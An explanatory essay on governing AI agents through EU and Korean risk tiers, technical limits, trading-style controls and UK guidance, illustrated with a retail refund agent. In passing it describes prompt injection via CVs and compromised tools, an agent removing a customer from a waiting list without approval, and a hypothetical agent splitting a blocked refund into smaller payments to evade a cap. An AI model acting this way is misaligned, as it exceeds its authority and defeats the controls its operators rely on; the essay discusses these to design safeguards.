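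A developer can still claim an exemption for a listed system if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past human decisions. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, cannot be exempted.

General-purpose models, such as the language models inside most agents, have their own rules based on capabilities, because their developers cannot list every use in advance. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such risk once training has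 used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A refund agent in a low tier may therefore run on a model whose developer has heavy duties.

### Two different pyramids

The Commission draws the four tiers as a pyramid and, as Teichmann notes, has called it a "pyramid of criticality". It sorts uses of AI by risk, and a use stays in its tier however the firm behaves. A hiring agent is still high-risk if the employer has had a spotless record for ten years, and a refund agent stays in a low tier even if the retailer has cheated customers for just as long. Readers can easily confuse this pyramid with Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, because both are widest at the mild end. The enforcement pyramid sorts a regulator's responses,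 and the regulator moves up or down it depending on the firm's conduct.

A country can fix duties by risk class and still enforce them responsively. The risk class determines what the employer must do, and if the employer doesn't do it, the regulator still has to decide whether to talk to the employer or fine it. Teichmann likens the light treatment of minimal-risk systems to Baldwin and Black's version of responsive regulation, but the likeness is limited because a fixed risk class doesn't depend on a firm's attitudes or on how well the regulator's methods are working.

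### What high-risk status requires

The developer must do most of the work, much of it before the first sale. The developer of a hiring agent must run a risk management process for as long as the agent is in use. This means identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimating them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, taking measures against them, and repeating these steps as evidence comes in. The training and test data must meet quality criteria. The agent must record events automatically so that people can later reconstruct what it did. The developer must also declare how accurate the agent is and protect it against errors and attacks, which would include instructions an applicant has hidden in a CV. A person must be able to understand and overrule the agent's output, and to stop the agent.

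Before selling the agent, the developer has to assess whether it meets these requirements. Developers of hiring and credit systems do this themselves. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body. So although the duties apply before any failure, an agent may go on sale without anyone outside the company having checked it.

Operators have fewer duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists in full. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the agent, and keep its logs for at least six months. The staff who oversee the agent must have the training and authority to do so. Operators must also tell people when the agent makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

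Under Article 26, an operator that has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the developer and the regulator without undue delay, and must suspend the agent. In the retailer's enforcement pyramid, suspension came near the top, after persuasion, a warning and a fine had all failed. Article 26 requires the operator to suspend the agent at the outset, even if the agent has harmed nobody and the regulator knows nothing about the risk. But the operator has to recognise the risk itself, and may lose money by doing so.

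### The same agent in three jobs

Annex III does not mention shop refunds. The European Commission places several similar tasks outside the high-risk tier, including handling complaints about loan decisions and checking whether a health insurance claim is valid. A shop refund usually matters less than a health insurance claim, so the refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk. It therefore belongs in the limited-risk tier. Its developer must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The size of the payments does not affect its tier, though it would under a scheme that classed agents by what they can do.

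Suppose the retailer now gives the agent access to its inbox for job applications. In the European Commission's *Employment* examples, a system that only proposes interview times and sends reminders is exempt, because that is a narrow procedural task. A system that ranks applicants or picks a "top five" is high-risk, even if a recruiter reads the list and can override it, because the ranking is a main basis for the recruiter's decision.

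If the developer sold the agent for handling refunds and the retailer uses it to rank applicants, the retailer also becomes the "provider" in law and takes on the developer's duties. It would then have to document and assess a system it did not build. The Digital Omnibus requires the original developer to help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the developer has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious developers will presumably put that in every contract, which could leave the retailer without much of the information it needs to carry out its new duties.

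The agent might also decide whether a customer may pay for a 900-dollar fridge in instalments. This requires judging whether the customer is likely to repay, and assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Helping the customer understand the application form or scoring a company is not high-risk. An operator that assesses people's credit must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. In the assessment, the operator must describe whom the system will affect, what harm they might suffer and what the operator will do if that harm occurs. A private employer that uses a hiring agent has to do this only if the employer provides public services.

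The operator's main duties under the Act compare as follows.

| Duty | Refunds | Ranking job applicants | Assessing consumer credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assign competent human oversight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor the agent and suspend it if a risk appears | No | Yes | Yes; a bank can meet the monitoring duty by following financial governance rules |
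| Keep logs for at least six months | No | Yes | Yes; a bank keeps them with its financial records |
| Tell people that the agent helps to decide about them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inform workers and their representatives | No | Yes, if it also assesses existing staff | No |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | No | Only if the employer is a public body or provides public services | Yes |

A "no" means only that the AI Act itself adds no such duty.

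### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III, and many guides still give it. The Digital Omnibus, which came into force in late July 2026, postponed them just in time. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates for the main rules:

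- **2 February 2025:** The first eight bans apply.
- **2 August 2025:** Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** Disclosure duties begin, and authorities can enforce the rules already in force, including those for general-purpose models.
- **2 December 2026:** The ninth ban applies, and extra time runs out for certain existing systems whose output needs marking as AI-generated.
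- **2 December 2027:** High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit.
- **2 August 2028:** High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products.

Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Developers that follow an official European standard are legally presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first such standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing (2025, updated October 2026). Several countries were also slow to set up their regulators. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) complains that the EU gave itself more time but left excessive duties unchanged.

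A system already on the market when the duties begin can also remain exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. Replacing the model inside an agent would presumably count as such a change.

The delay weakens the argument from legal certainty, because a developer that prepared for August 2026 spent its money early, while a slower competitor got sixteen more months to comply. The delay also means that nobody can yet measure whether the high-risk duties prevent harm, so the case for them still rests on reasoning and on experience with other dangerous products.

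### South Korea's single strict class

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, so its duties for hiring and lending systems began nearly two years before the EU's will. The Act has one strict class, "high-impact" AI, for systems that may seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, energy and transport. The list covers hiring and loan screening in the same entry but does not include shop refunds.

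A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. If the system is high-impact, the company must plan how to manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically possible, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep records of all this. A company must also tell users beforehand that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, so a refund agent built on a language model would need a notice in South Korea as well as in France.

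Unlike the EU's law, the Korean law bans no use outright. Its duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, and it has nothing as detailed as the EU's Article 26 for an employer that only uses another company's hiring tool. The Korean government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Both laws set strict rules for hiring and credit but not for refunds, and they differ more in what they require of the firms involved.

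### How much risk may remain

Placing a use in the high-risk tier does not settle how safe it has to be. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer to reduce each risk until the remaining, or residual, risk is acceptable, and the overall residual risk must be acceptable too. No hiring agent will judge every applicant correctly, and the article does not require it to.

Teichmann interprets this using the rule from safety regulation that risks should be kept "as low as reasonably practicable". This means a firm must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. On this reading, the banned practices carry risks that no precaution could make tolerable, high-risk systems are tolerable only once the developer has reduced their risks this far, and minimal-risk systems are acceptable as they are.

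A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the choice of test. Suppose a hiring agent wrongly rejects 300 suitable applicants a year, and preventing one wrongful rejection is worth $500. The developer could take any of these steps, one after another.

| Step | Yearly cost | Wrongful rejections prevented | Cost of preventing each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a faulty rule about career gaps | $5,000 | 200 | $25 |
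| Add a second model that rechecks rejections | $50,000 | 50 | $1,000 |
| Retrain the agent on far more data | $400,000 | 20 | $20,000 |

Under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the developer can stop after removing the faulty rule, which leaves 100 wrongful rejections. If "grossly more" means over three times the benefit, the limit rises to 1,500 dollars and the developer must also add the second model, which leaves 50. Neither test requires retraining. But Article 9 requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", and retraining is feasible. Read literally, it would require all three steps and leave 30.

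Teichmann's interpretation is more practical and has some support in the text, because Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or information. Still, a developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith about the retraining, and no court has yet decided the question.

A count of wrongful rejections also doesn't show who the applicants are. If all 50 applicants still wrongly rejected are disabled, the agent may be discriminating unlawfully even though its overall error rate looks good. Teichmann points out that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to decide over time what is acceptable. While most of the standards remain unfinished, developers must decide much of this themselves. What counts as acceptable will also change as methods improve, because the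 Act ties its requirements to the state of the art.

The size of the firm matters less than the level of risk. The Digital Omnibus lets small, medium-sized and slightly larger firms document their systems on a simplified form and scale their quality management to their size, but they must still reach the same level of protection. Losing a job because of an AI agent does the same harm whether the agent belongs to a start-up or a large company.

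Proportionality limits regulators as well as firms. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies the principle to the evaluations that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must run. An evaluation should yield meaningful information about risk without excessively burdening the developer. The article describes an opportunity for scientists to develop methods for balancing these aims in practice.

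For example, to find out whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network, a regulator could begin with a short automated test. If the model cannot complete even the easy tasks, a six-week exercise with hired experts would probably add little and would be hard to justify. If the model completes nearly all of them, the longer exercise may be the only way to find out how dangerous it is. The model's legal class is the same in both cases, but the regulator can reasonably demand more or less depending on the first test's result.

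## The case for limiting agents by technical means from the start

A technical limit can block a bad payment directly, which a legal duty to oversee the agent cannot do, however early the law imposes it. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent issue a 40-dollar refund every two seconds. In an hour it would pay out 72,000 dollars, perhaps before the employee overseeing it noticed. A payment system capped at 5,000 dollars a day would stop the agent after 125 refunds, or about four minutes. People who favour technical limits would start every agent under limits like this and loosen them only as the agent proves reliable.

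### Why threats may not be enough

The threat of a fine may influence the retailer's managers but not the agent that decides each refund, for the reasons given in *Governing AI Agents*. If so, the threat can work only through choices the managers make before the agent is deployed. Supporters of technical limits conclude that the law should address those choices directly by requiring the managers to restrict what the agent can do.

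*How to Count AIs* is more hopeful about deterring agents, but even its approach depends on finding the right agent to punish. It distinguishes thin identity, which connects an agent's action to a responsible person or company, from thick identity, which picks out an agent as a lasting unit with its own goals. Deterrence requires thick identity, because a sanction that falls on a different agent does not deter the one that caused the harm. Thick identity is hard to establish because agents can copy themselves, pass work to other models and vanish when a task ends. The article proposes a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI agents, with assets that a court could seize, but this would require new laws. *Superintelligence and Law* adds that developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could lose them business.

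Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at what happens after a failure. They argue that a firm cannot rely only on policies for reviewing an agent's decisions, and must also restrict the agent's scope by technical means. Review is useful if it shows why the agent acted and how to prevent a repeat. But a language model's explanation of its own reasoning may have nothing to do with the real cause, and the agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates experience. The retailer therefore learns little from one wrong refund about how to prevent the next. Firms also have a reason to avoid detailed monitoring, because it produces evidence that a regulator can use against them.

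Reed and colleagues claim that data protection law gives some support for compulsory limits, because deploying AI without them can itself be a breach. One of their two examples, the UK regulator's case against Snap, was about the risk assessment for a chatbot, so it is weak authority for limiting an agent that makes payments.

The argument also does not show that the law needs to require a payment cap, because the threat of a fine may be enough to persuade the retailer to set one. The retailer would probably cap payments even without that threat, since it loses money when the agent overpays. It has less reason to prevent wrongful rejections, which save it money, or leaks of personal details, which mostly hurt its customers. The case for compulsory limits is strongest for mistakes like these. A payment cap would not prevent them, but other limits could. For example, the retailer could let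 the agent pay a claim or pass it to a member of staff, but not reject it.

### Seven limits on the refund agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives official advice on technical limits on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote it with five other cyber security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is not binding.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to look up the order in question, but not every customer's history. Its payment tool could reject any card except the one that paid for the goods. Safin and Balta call this kind of restriction tool fencing. Because the tool enforces the limit, a fraudster can't get around it by persuading the model to try another card. ASD illustrates the danger of wide access with an imaginary purchasing agent whose company,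 to save trouble, has given it broad access to money, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments.

Isolation stops a failure in one system from spreading to others. In another of ASD's scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool that a customer support agent relies on. That agent is poorly isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker reaches them too. A retailer could instead run its refund agent with no connection to the payroll or hiring systems and no ability to edit its own logs. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, mention a platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA that keeps each agent in a sealed environment. If an agent tries to leave that environment, separate hardware can cut it off.

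The attack on the support agent also succeeds because the system checks permissions only at start-up. Authorising each action closes that gap. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which software outside the model intercepts every request. The software identifies who is requesting which action on which record, and compares this with written rules. The request is blocked if no rule permits it or if the checking software fails. In early measurements on one machine, each check took less than 10 milliseconds. For the refund agent, the rules might require that the order exists, that the refund does not exceed the price, and that nobody has refunded the order already, but they cannot establish whether the kettle was really cracked.

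Caps limit the total harm that permitted actions can do. Besides a maximum for each refund, the retailer can set limits per customer, per hour and per day, but a limit that suits normal days may be too low for busy ones. An agent that normally pays 60 refunds a day averaging 40 dollars spends 2,400 dollars, well under a daily cap of 5,000. If returns triple after Christmas, it will need 7,200 dollars a day, so it will reach the cap by late afternoon and customers with valid claims will have to wait.

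Human approval suits actions that are hard to undo. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that one agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. ASD wants designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always stops at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent stops when it judges that it needs help. An agent following a fraudster's hidden instruction may not stop to ask for help, so escalation is a poor substitute for a checkpoint when large sums are at stake. A checkpoint helps only if staff review the requests properly.

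An automatic halt stops the agent when something looks wrong, such as ten refunds to one card in an hour, without waiting for anyone to notice. ASD recommends that systems automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is a little like an enforcement pyramid, but it responds to the agent's conduct instead of the firm's and involves no persuasion.

The retailer also needs to know which agent is acting. ASD advises developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent not on it. The retailer can then revoke one agent's credentials while the others keep working.

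| Limit | Who can impose it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The retailer, if the developer lets it set permissions separately | Staff time, and failed tasks if the access is too narrow |
| Isolation | The retailer or the company that hosts the agent | The agent cannot use information in other systems, such as delivery records |
| Authorisation of each action | The retailer or its software supplier | Writing the rules and keeping them up to date |
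| Caps on money and rate | The retailer or its payment company | Delayed refunds at busy times |
| Human approval | The retailer | Wages, and longer waits for customers |
| Automatic halt | The retailer, the hosting company or the payment company | False alarms, and staff to take over |
| Revocable identity | The retailer for its own register, a government for a public one | Running the register and checking agents against it |

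A regulator could make any of these limits compulsory, but would depend on firms to put them in place. Small retailers would depend on the developers who sell them agents. If an agent works only with full access to the retailer's accounts, the retailer can do little to restrict that access.

### A public register of agents

A retailer's private register does not help outsiders find out who is responsible for an agent. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments should create public registers for agents that act in markets with little supervision. She compares them with company registers, which let anyone who wants to sue a company look up where to send the legal papers without tracking down its shareholders. No such record exists for an agent that spends several days signing contracts on its own, so the other party may not know whom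 to sue.

Registration could also give the state a way to stop an agent. Under Hadfield's proposal, the law could require anyone doing business with an agent to check that its registration is valid. If the agent broke the law, or its training did not meet legal requirements, the authorities could revoke the registration. The agent would then quickly lose its economic value, so the people behind it would have a reason to keep it within the law. Private registers could do some of this, but they bind only their members.

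A public register would add little for the retailer's own refund agent. Customers know which shop they are dealing with, and consumer law already holds the shop responsible. The register would matter more if customers used their own agents. Suppose an unknown agent contacts the retailer and claims refunds for 300 people. The retailer could check the agent's registration before paying, and would know whom to pursue if the claims were false.

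Existing technical standards do not fill this gap. Blycha and colleagues point out that these standards can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it. They propose a register that links each agent to a legal person and attaches legal terms that software can check whenever the agent acts. They are promoting their own design, and they list empirical validation among its open questions.

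Whoever runs a register would also have to decide what counts as one agent. A retailer might run 50 copies of its refund agent on a busy day, and revoking the registration of one copy would achieve little if the other 49 had the same fault. Revocation also works only where somebody checks the registration, so it would not stop an agent from breaking into a computer system.

### Matching limits to agency and autonomy

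An agent that only drafts replies does not need a payment cap. Safin and Balta's five-level scales for agency and autonomy are one way to decide which agents need tighter limits.

| Level | Agency | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works only with the information it receives | A person orders each task |
| 2 | Uses safe internal tools, such as a form checker | A person and the agent work back and forth |
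| 3 | Reads outside sources but cannot change them | The agent plans, and pauses to confirm its direction |
| 4 | Makes changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts | The agent acts, but waits for approval before important steps |
| 5 | Makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments | The agent acts alone while a person monitors it |

The refund agent has level 5 agency because it makes payments. If it can pay refunds of up to 50 dollars alone but needs approval for larger ones, its autonomy is level 5 for small refunds and level 4 for large ones. Safin and Balta consider agents near the top of both scales the most valuable, but also the hardest to deploy, for technical and legal reasons. They see fewer problems with an agent that makes important changes only on a person's orders, or one that works alone but can only read data.

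Simple arithmetic shows why Safin and Balta would narrow an agent's agency as its autonomy rises. The expected monthly loss from wrong refunds is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*,

where *N* is the number of refunds, *e* is the share that the agent gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that people catch in time, and *L* is the average loss from an error they miss. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds, gets 1 percent wrong and loses 100 dollars on each uncorrected error. If clerks review every refund and catch four errors in five, the retailer loses 200 dollars a month. Without the clerks, it loses 1,000. To get back to 200 without them, it could limit the agent to small refunds, so that the average error costs 20 dollars. It could also find a model that errs only 0.2 percent of the time. Safin and Balta accept that a better model may safely do alone what a weaker one could do only with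 approval.

Their scales don't account for the size of a payment. An agent that can pay 38 dollars and one that can pay 50,000 dollars are both at level 5, although one mistake by the second could cost over a thousand times as much. A regulator that based duties on these levels would still need to set monetary caps.

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose limiting tendencies within the model. They use "agency" differently from Safin and Balta, and divide it into three parts: how rigidly a model keeps to its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without consulting anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal when blocked. Two refund agents with identical tools could differ on all three. If the payment system rejects a 90-dollar refund, an agent with low persistence might pass the claim to a clerk, while a very persistent one might try two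 payments of 45 dollars.

Boddy and Joseph propose training small statistical detectors to read these tendencies from the model's internal activity. Software would then turn each tendency up or down to a chosen setting, like a slider. They suggest four ways in which regulation could use the measurements:

- Developers of high-risk agents would have to test them before release, under hostile conditions, to show that they stay controllable and within their permitted level.
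- Each industry or use would have its own maximum, so a model might have to run with less independence in a hospital than in a shop.
- Insurers would charge more for agents with higher levels, unless the developer added safety measures.
- Governments would set a ceiling for all developers, to prevent harm on the scale of a whole society.

These proposals depend on a measurement that nobody has yet shown to be reliable for this purpose. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it still needs to be validated empirically across different uses and kinds of agent. Even if the sliders worked, they would act inside the model, so the retailer would still want its payment system to block the second $45 payment.

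### Limits in automated securities trading

Financial regulators already require hard limits on software that acts faster than people can follow. In January 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) proposed such limits for brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. It cited the increased speed and automation of trading. The final rule, published under the same title that November (Federal Register, 2010), requires controls designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. Brokers must also restrict access to authorised people and ensure that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

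The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, according to the official text on govinfo, so a customer in a hurry cannot switch them off. The broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

The UK's rules, which began as EU law, are more detailed. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to set limits on the price, value and number of a trading algorithm's orders, among other things, before deploying it. The firm's systems must block orders outside set ranges and cap the number of messages the algorithm can send. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must shut off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also have "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or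 all orders that have not yet gone through, and it must know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order. A kill switch does not reverse completed trades, just as halting the refund agent would not recover money it had already paid.

Exchanges add a second layer of protection. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to run their own controls, make members have kill functionality, and set policies for suspending a member's access. A payment company could similarly protect a retailer by refusing a sudden surge of refunds if the retailer's own cap failed.

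The UK's rules also require an investment firm to base its market and credit risk limits on factors that include its capital, its reliance on outside suppliers and how long it has used algorithmic trading. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after its risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

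These rules are a useful precedent because they limit software in advance without requiring a person to approve every order. But the same limits may catch fewer errors in refunds, because a refund for a kettle that was never cracked looks like any other refund, whereas a share price ten times the market price is visibly wrong. The rules also depend on firms obeying them. The *Market Access Rule* page from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists firms' failure to set reasonable order limits among its findings.

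US banking regulators have not set comparable rules for AI agents. Joshi and colleagues note that the regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI but leaves each bank responsible for governing what the guidance does not cover.

### Widening the limits on evidence

Tight limits can make an agent pointless. If a clerk has to approve every refund, the retailer pays for both the agent and the clerk. If the agent never handles refunds above 50 dollars, nobody learns whether it could manage larger ones. ASD advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of that advice might rule out the refund agent, since it handles money and personal data.

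Supporters reply that limits can be relaxed as evidence accumulates. ASD itself recommends introducing agents in phases, giving them more access and independence when evaluations justify it and less after failures. ASD (2026) repeated in July that organisations should begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's powers. California's permits for driverless cars follow a similar principle.

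Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorted incoming documents and emailed them to the right department. One version required an expert to confirm each email. As the agent's accuracy improved, its designers dropped this step, and the agent now refers only uncertain cases. This is encouraging, but a misdirected email is usually easier to correct than a misdirected payment, because the recipient can forward it.

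The retailer could gather evidence safely by letting the agent propose larger refunds while clerks make the final decision. On the earlier figures for the 50-dollar cap, reviewing larger refunds costs more than it saves once the agent gets fewer than one in 60 wrong. If its error rate were exactly one in 60, the chance of 180 correct proposals in a row would be (59/60)¹⁸⁰, or just under 5 percent. A run that long is therefore fairly strong evidence that its error rate is lower. If the clerks notice only four errors in five, the retailer needs a run of about 225 proposals without a noticed error.

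Such a record soon goes out of date. Fraudsters may change their methods once they learn that the agent pays larger refunds by itself, and a new model could make different mistakes. The UK's trading rules require firms to retest an algorithm after substantial changes. The retailer also has a reason to accept weak evidence, because wider limits save it wages while customers bear some of the harm from errors. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the standard of evidence itself.

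Limits can also widen without anyone really deciding to widen them. Joshi and colleagues cite an account of financial firms that relaxed confirmation requirements and raised thresholds little by little, until their agents had the powers of a high-risk system but only the oversight of a cautious trial. The retailer could guard against this by allowing only a named manager to raise a limit, requiring written evidence each time, and restoring the old limit automatically if errors increase.

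## The case for relying on guidance and existing law

If the refund agent rejects a valid claim for a cracked kettle, the retailer is already in breach of consumer law. The customer has the same rights over faulty goods whether a clerk or an agent handles the claim. Since the firm is responsible for the result either way, people who favour guidance and existing law would let it choose between payment caps, staff approval and a better model. They would add new rules only where existing ones fall short.

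Organizations have tried to blame their software, with little success. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. Reed and colleagues report that the authority argued no human had decided to discriminate, and that the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger.

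### Reasons to hold back from new rules

The most common reason for relying on guidance and existing law is the pace of change. "Legislation will never keep up," said Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). His example was "buy now, pay later" credit, which took about six years to come under the FCA's rules, although the FCA intervened before then. AI is moving faster than consumer credit did. In a speech the same month, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that the length of software task the latest models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024 (Breeden, 2026). At the later rate, the length would grow eightfold in a year, and a law can easily take longer than a year to draft and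 pass.

A rule can be sensible when lawmakers write it and wasteful soon afterwards. Suppose a retailer's AI agents get 5 percent of refunds wrong, and a new law requires a clerk to check every refund. If the retailer handles 1,000 refunds a month, each uncorrected error loses 100 dollars, and clerks catch four errors in five, the checks save 4,000 dollars a month. At 2 dollars each, they cost 2,000 dollars. If a better model then cuts the error rate to 1 percent, the checks save only 800 dollars and still cost 2,000. Without the law, the retailer could drop most of the checks, but it might also drop the ones that protect only its customers.

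Evidence about which mandates work is also scarce. The EU's duties for high-risk systems, for instance, are still untried. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators know enough, or can find out enough, about each firm's use of autonomous AI to prescribe how to manage the risks. An official can easily check that a firm has completed a required test, but the test improves safety only if lawmakers picked the right one. A requirement that suits credit scoring may be wrong for moderating online posts.

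Sector regulators may know better what to look for. The DRCF's example of a shop's AI assistant shows how its members' laws apply differently to the same software. If the assistant decides on its own whether to offer credit, data protection law may require meaningful human involvement. If it searches other shops' websites, it might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, and the shop would have to assess the risk of customers coming across fraud or content harmful to children. The example only partly supports relying on existing law, because lawmakers wrote those duties with search engines in mind, and a shop could become subject to them because its assistant checked a competitor's price.

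Mistakes in early legislation can be hard to undo, whereas a regulator can correct guidance quickly. Firms that prepare promptly for a new law also lose out if lawmakers then change course, as the EU's delay showed. But waiting for lawmakers to gather evidence harms people outside those firms. A retailer saves money during the wait, for example, while the job applicants its agent wrongly rejects bear the loss.

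### Advice and binding law in the UK

The DRCF published its non-binding paper to encourage debate, and warns readers not to take it as current or future policy. But its four members agree in the paper that agents are subject to existing UK law, which is binding.

The CMA's March 2026 guidance advises firms to test an agent before deploying it, or to check that the supplier has done so. Firms should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. If an agent goes wrong, firms should act especially fast when it deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. The law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that none of this is legally binding. The binding duties come from legislation such as the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which covers faulty goods, and regulations from 2013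 that let customers cancel some purchases after changing their minds.

The retailer has probably broken no consumer law if it skips the recommended tests but its agent handles every claim correctly. If the agent rejects valid claims, the retailer still owes those customers their refunds, even if it followed all the guidance.

A firm that followed guidance may not owe a fine, however. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that such a firm need only put things right for the future. Regulators also find it hard to justify heavy penalties for isolated failures, because good management can reduce errors but not eliminate them. Reed and colleagues argue that, in practice, a duty to achieve a result becomes something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. Their examples come from the FCA and the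 data protection regulator, and the CMA may be less lenient.

Relying on guidance also requires regulators to have issued it. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues found that the data protection regulator's AI guidance covered only systems older than generative AI. That regulator, the FCA and the communications regulator Ofcom were still researching or consulting on autonomous AI. Reed and colleagues also report that firms hesitate to pay for safeguards that their regulator might later find inadequate.

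### Doubts among financial regulators

The case for existing law is strongest where it is already demanding, as in finance. Suppose the retailer's agent also arranges store credit. The FCA has no rules specific to AI agents, but its Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named individuals must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their part of the business. A manager who is personally accountable is less likely than a company to treat a fine as a cost of growing quickly.

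Rathi wants to rely more on tools like these. In February 2026, according to Insurance Times' *We're moving to an outcomes-based approach* (2026), he signalled that the FCA would write fewer new rules and use the Consumer Duty and its supervisory powers instead. But in June he said that some areas would still need detailed rules, and the FCA already enforces hard limits on trading algorithms.

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how well this approach would hold up. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) found the framework sound but expected strain as people hand more work to AI. He described five roles for the human, from operator, who uses AI as a tool, to observer, who monitors while AI acts within set limits. Different parts of the law come under strain at different points in this range.

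| Part of the law | What it does | Role at which Mills first sees a pressure point |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory perimeter | Sets which activities need FCA authorisation | Consultant: AI recommends and a person decides |
| Operational resilience | Requires firms to plan for disruption to important services | Approver: AI prepares an action and a person authorises it |
| Senior Managers Regime | Makes named managers accountable | Observer: AI acts and a person monitors |
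| Consumer Duty | Requires firms to aim for good customer outcomes | Observer |

It may be hard to prove that anyone had meaningful control, or that a customer understood thousands of small decisions made over a year. Even so, the firms Mills consulted wanted clearer guidance, for instance on which steps count as reasonable, rather than changes to the system. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, endorsed the existing approach, and the FCA said it would publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expects the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime to stay as they are while the FCA reviews the perimeter within three to six months.

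The most awkward problem for this view is that clearer guidance cannot help where the law does not apply. About 26 percent of the consumers surveyed for Mills trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realise that they won't have the usual routes to compensation. A chatbot could steer a customer towards a bad loan, and its developer would owe none of the duties that a bank would. Ofcom met a similar gap when it investigated the platform X over illegal AI-generated images. It could examine how X handled the risk of users encountering such images there, but Reed and colleagues note that its powers did not cover how the standalone Grok service created images.

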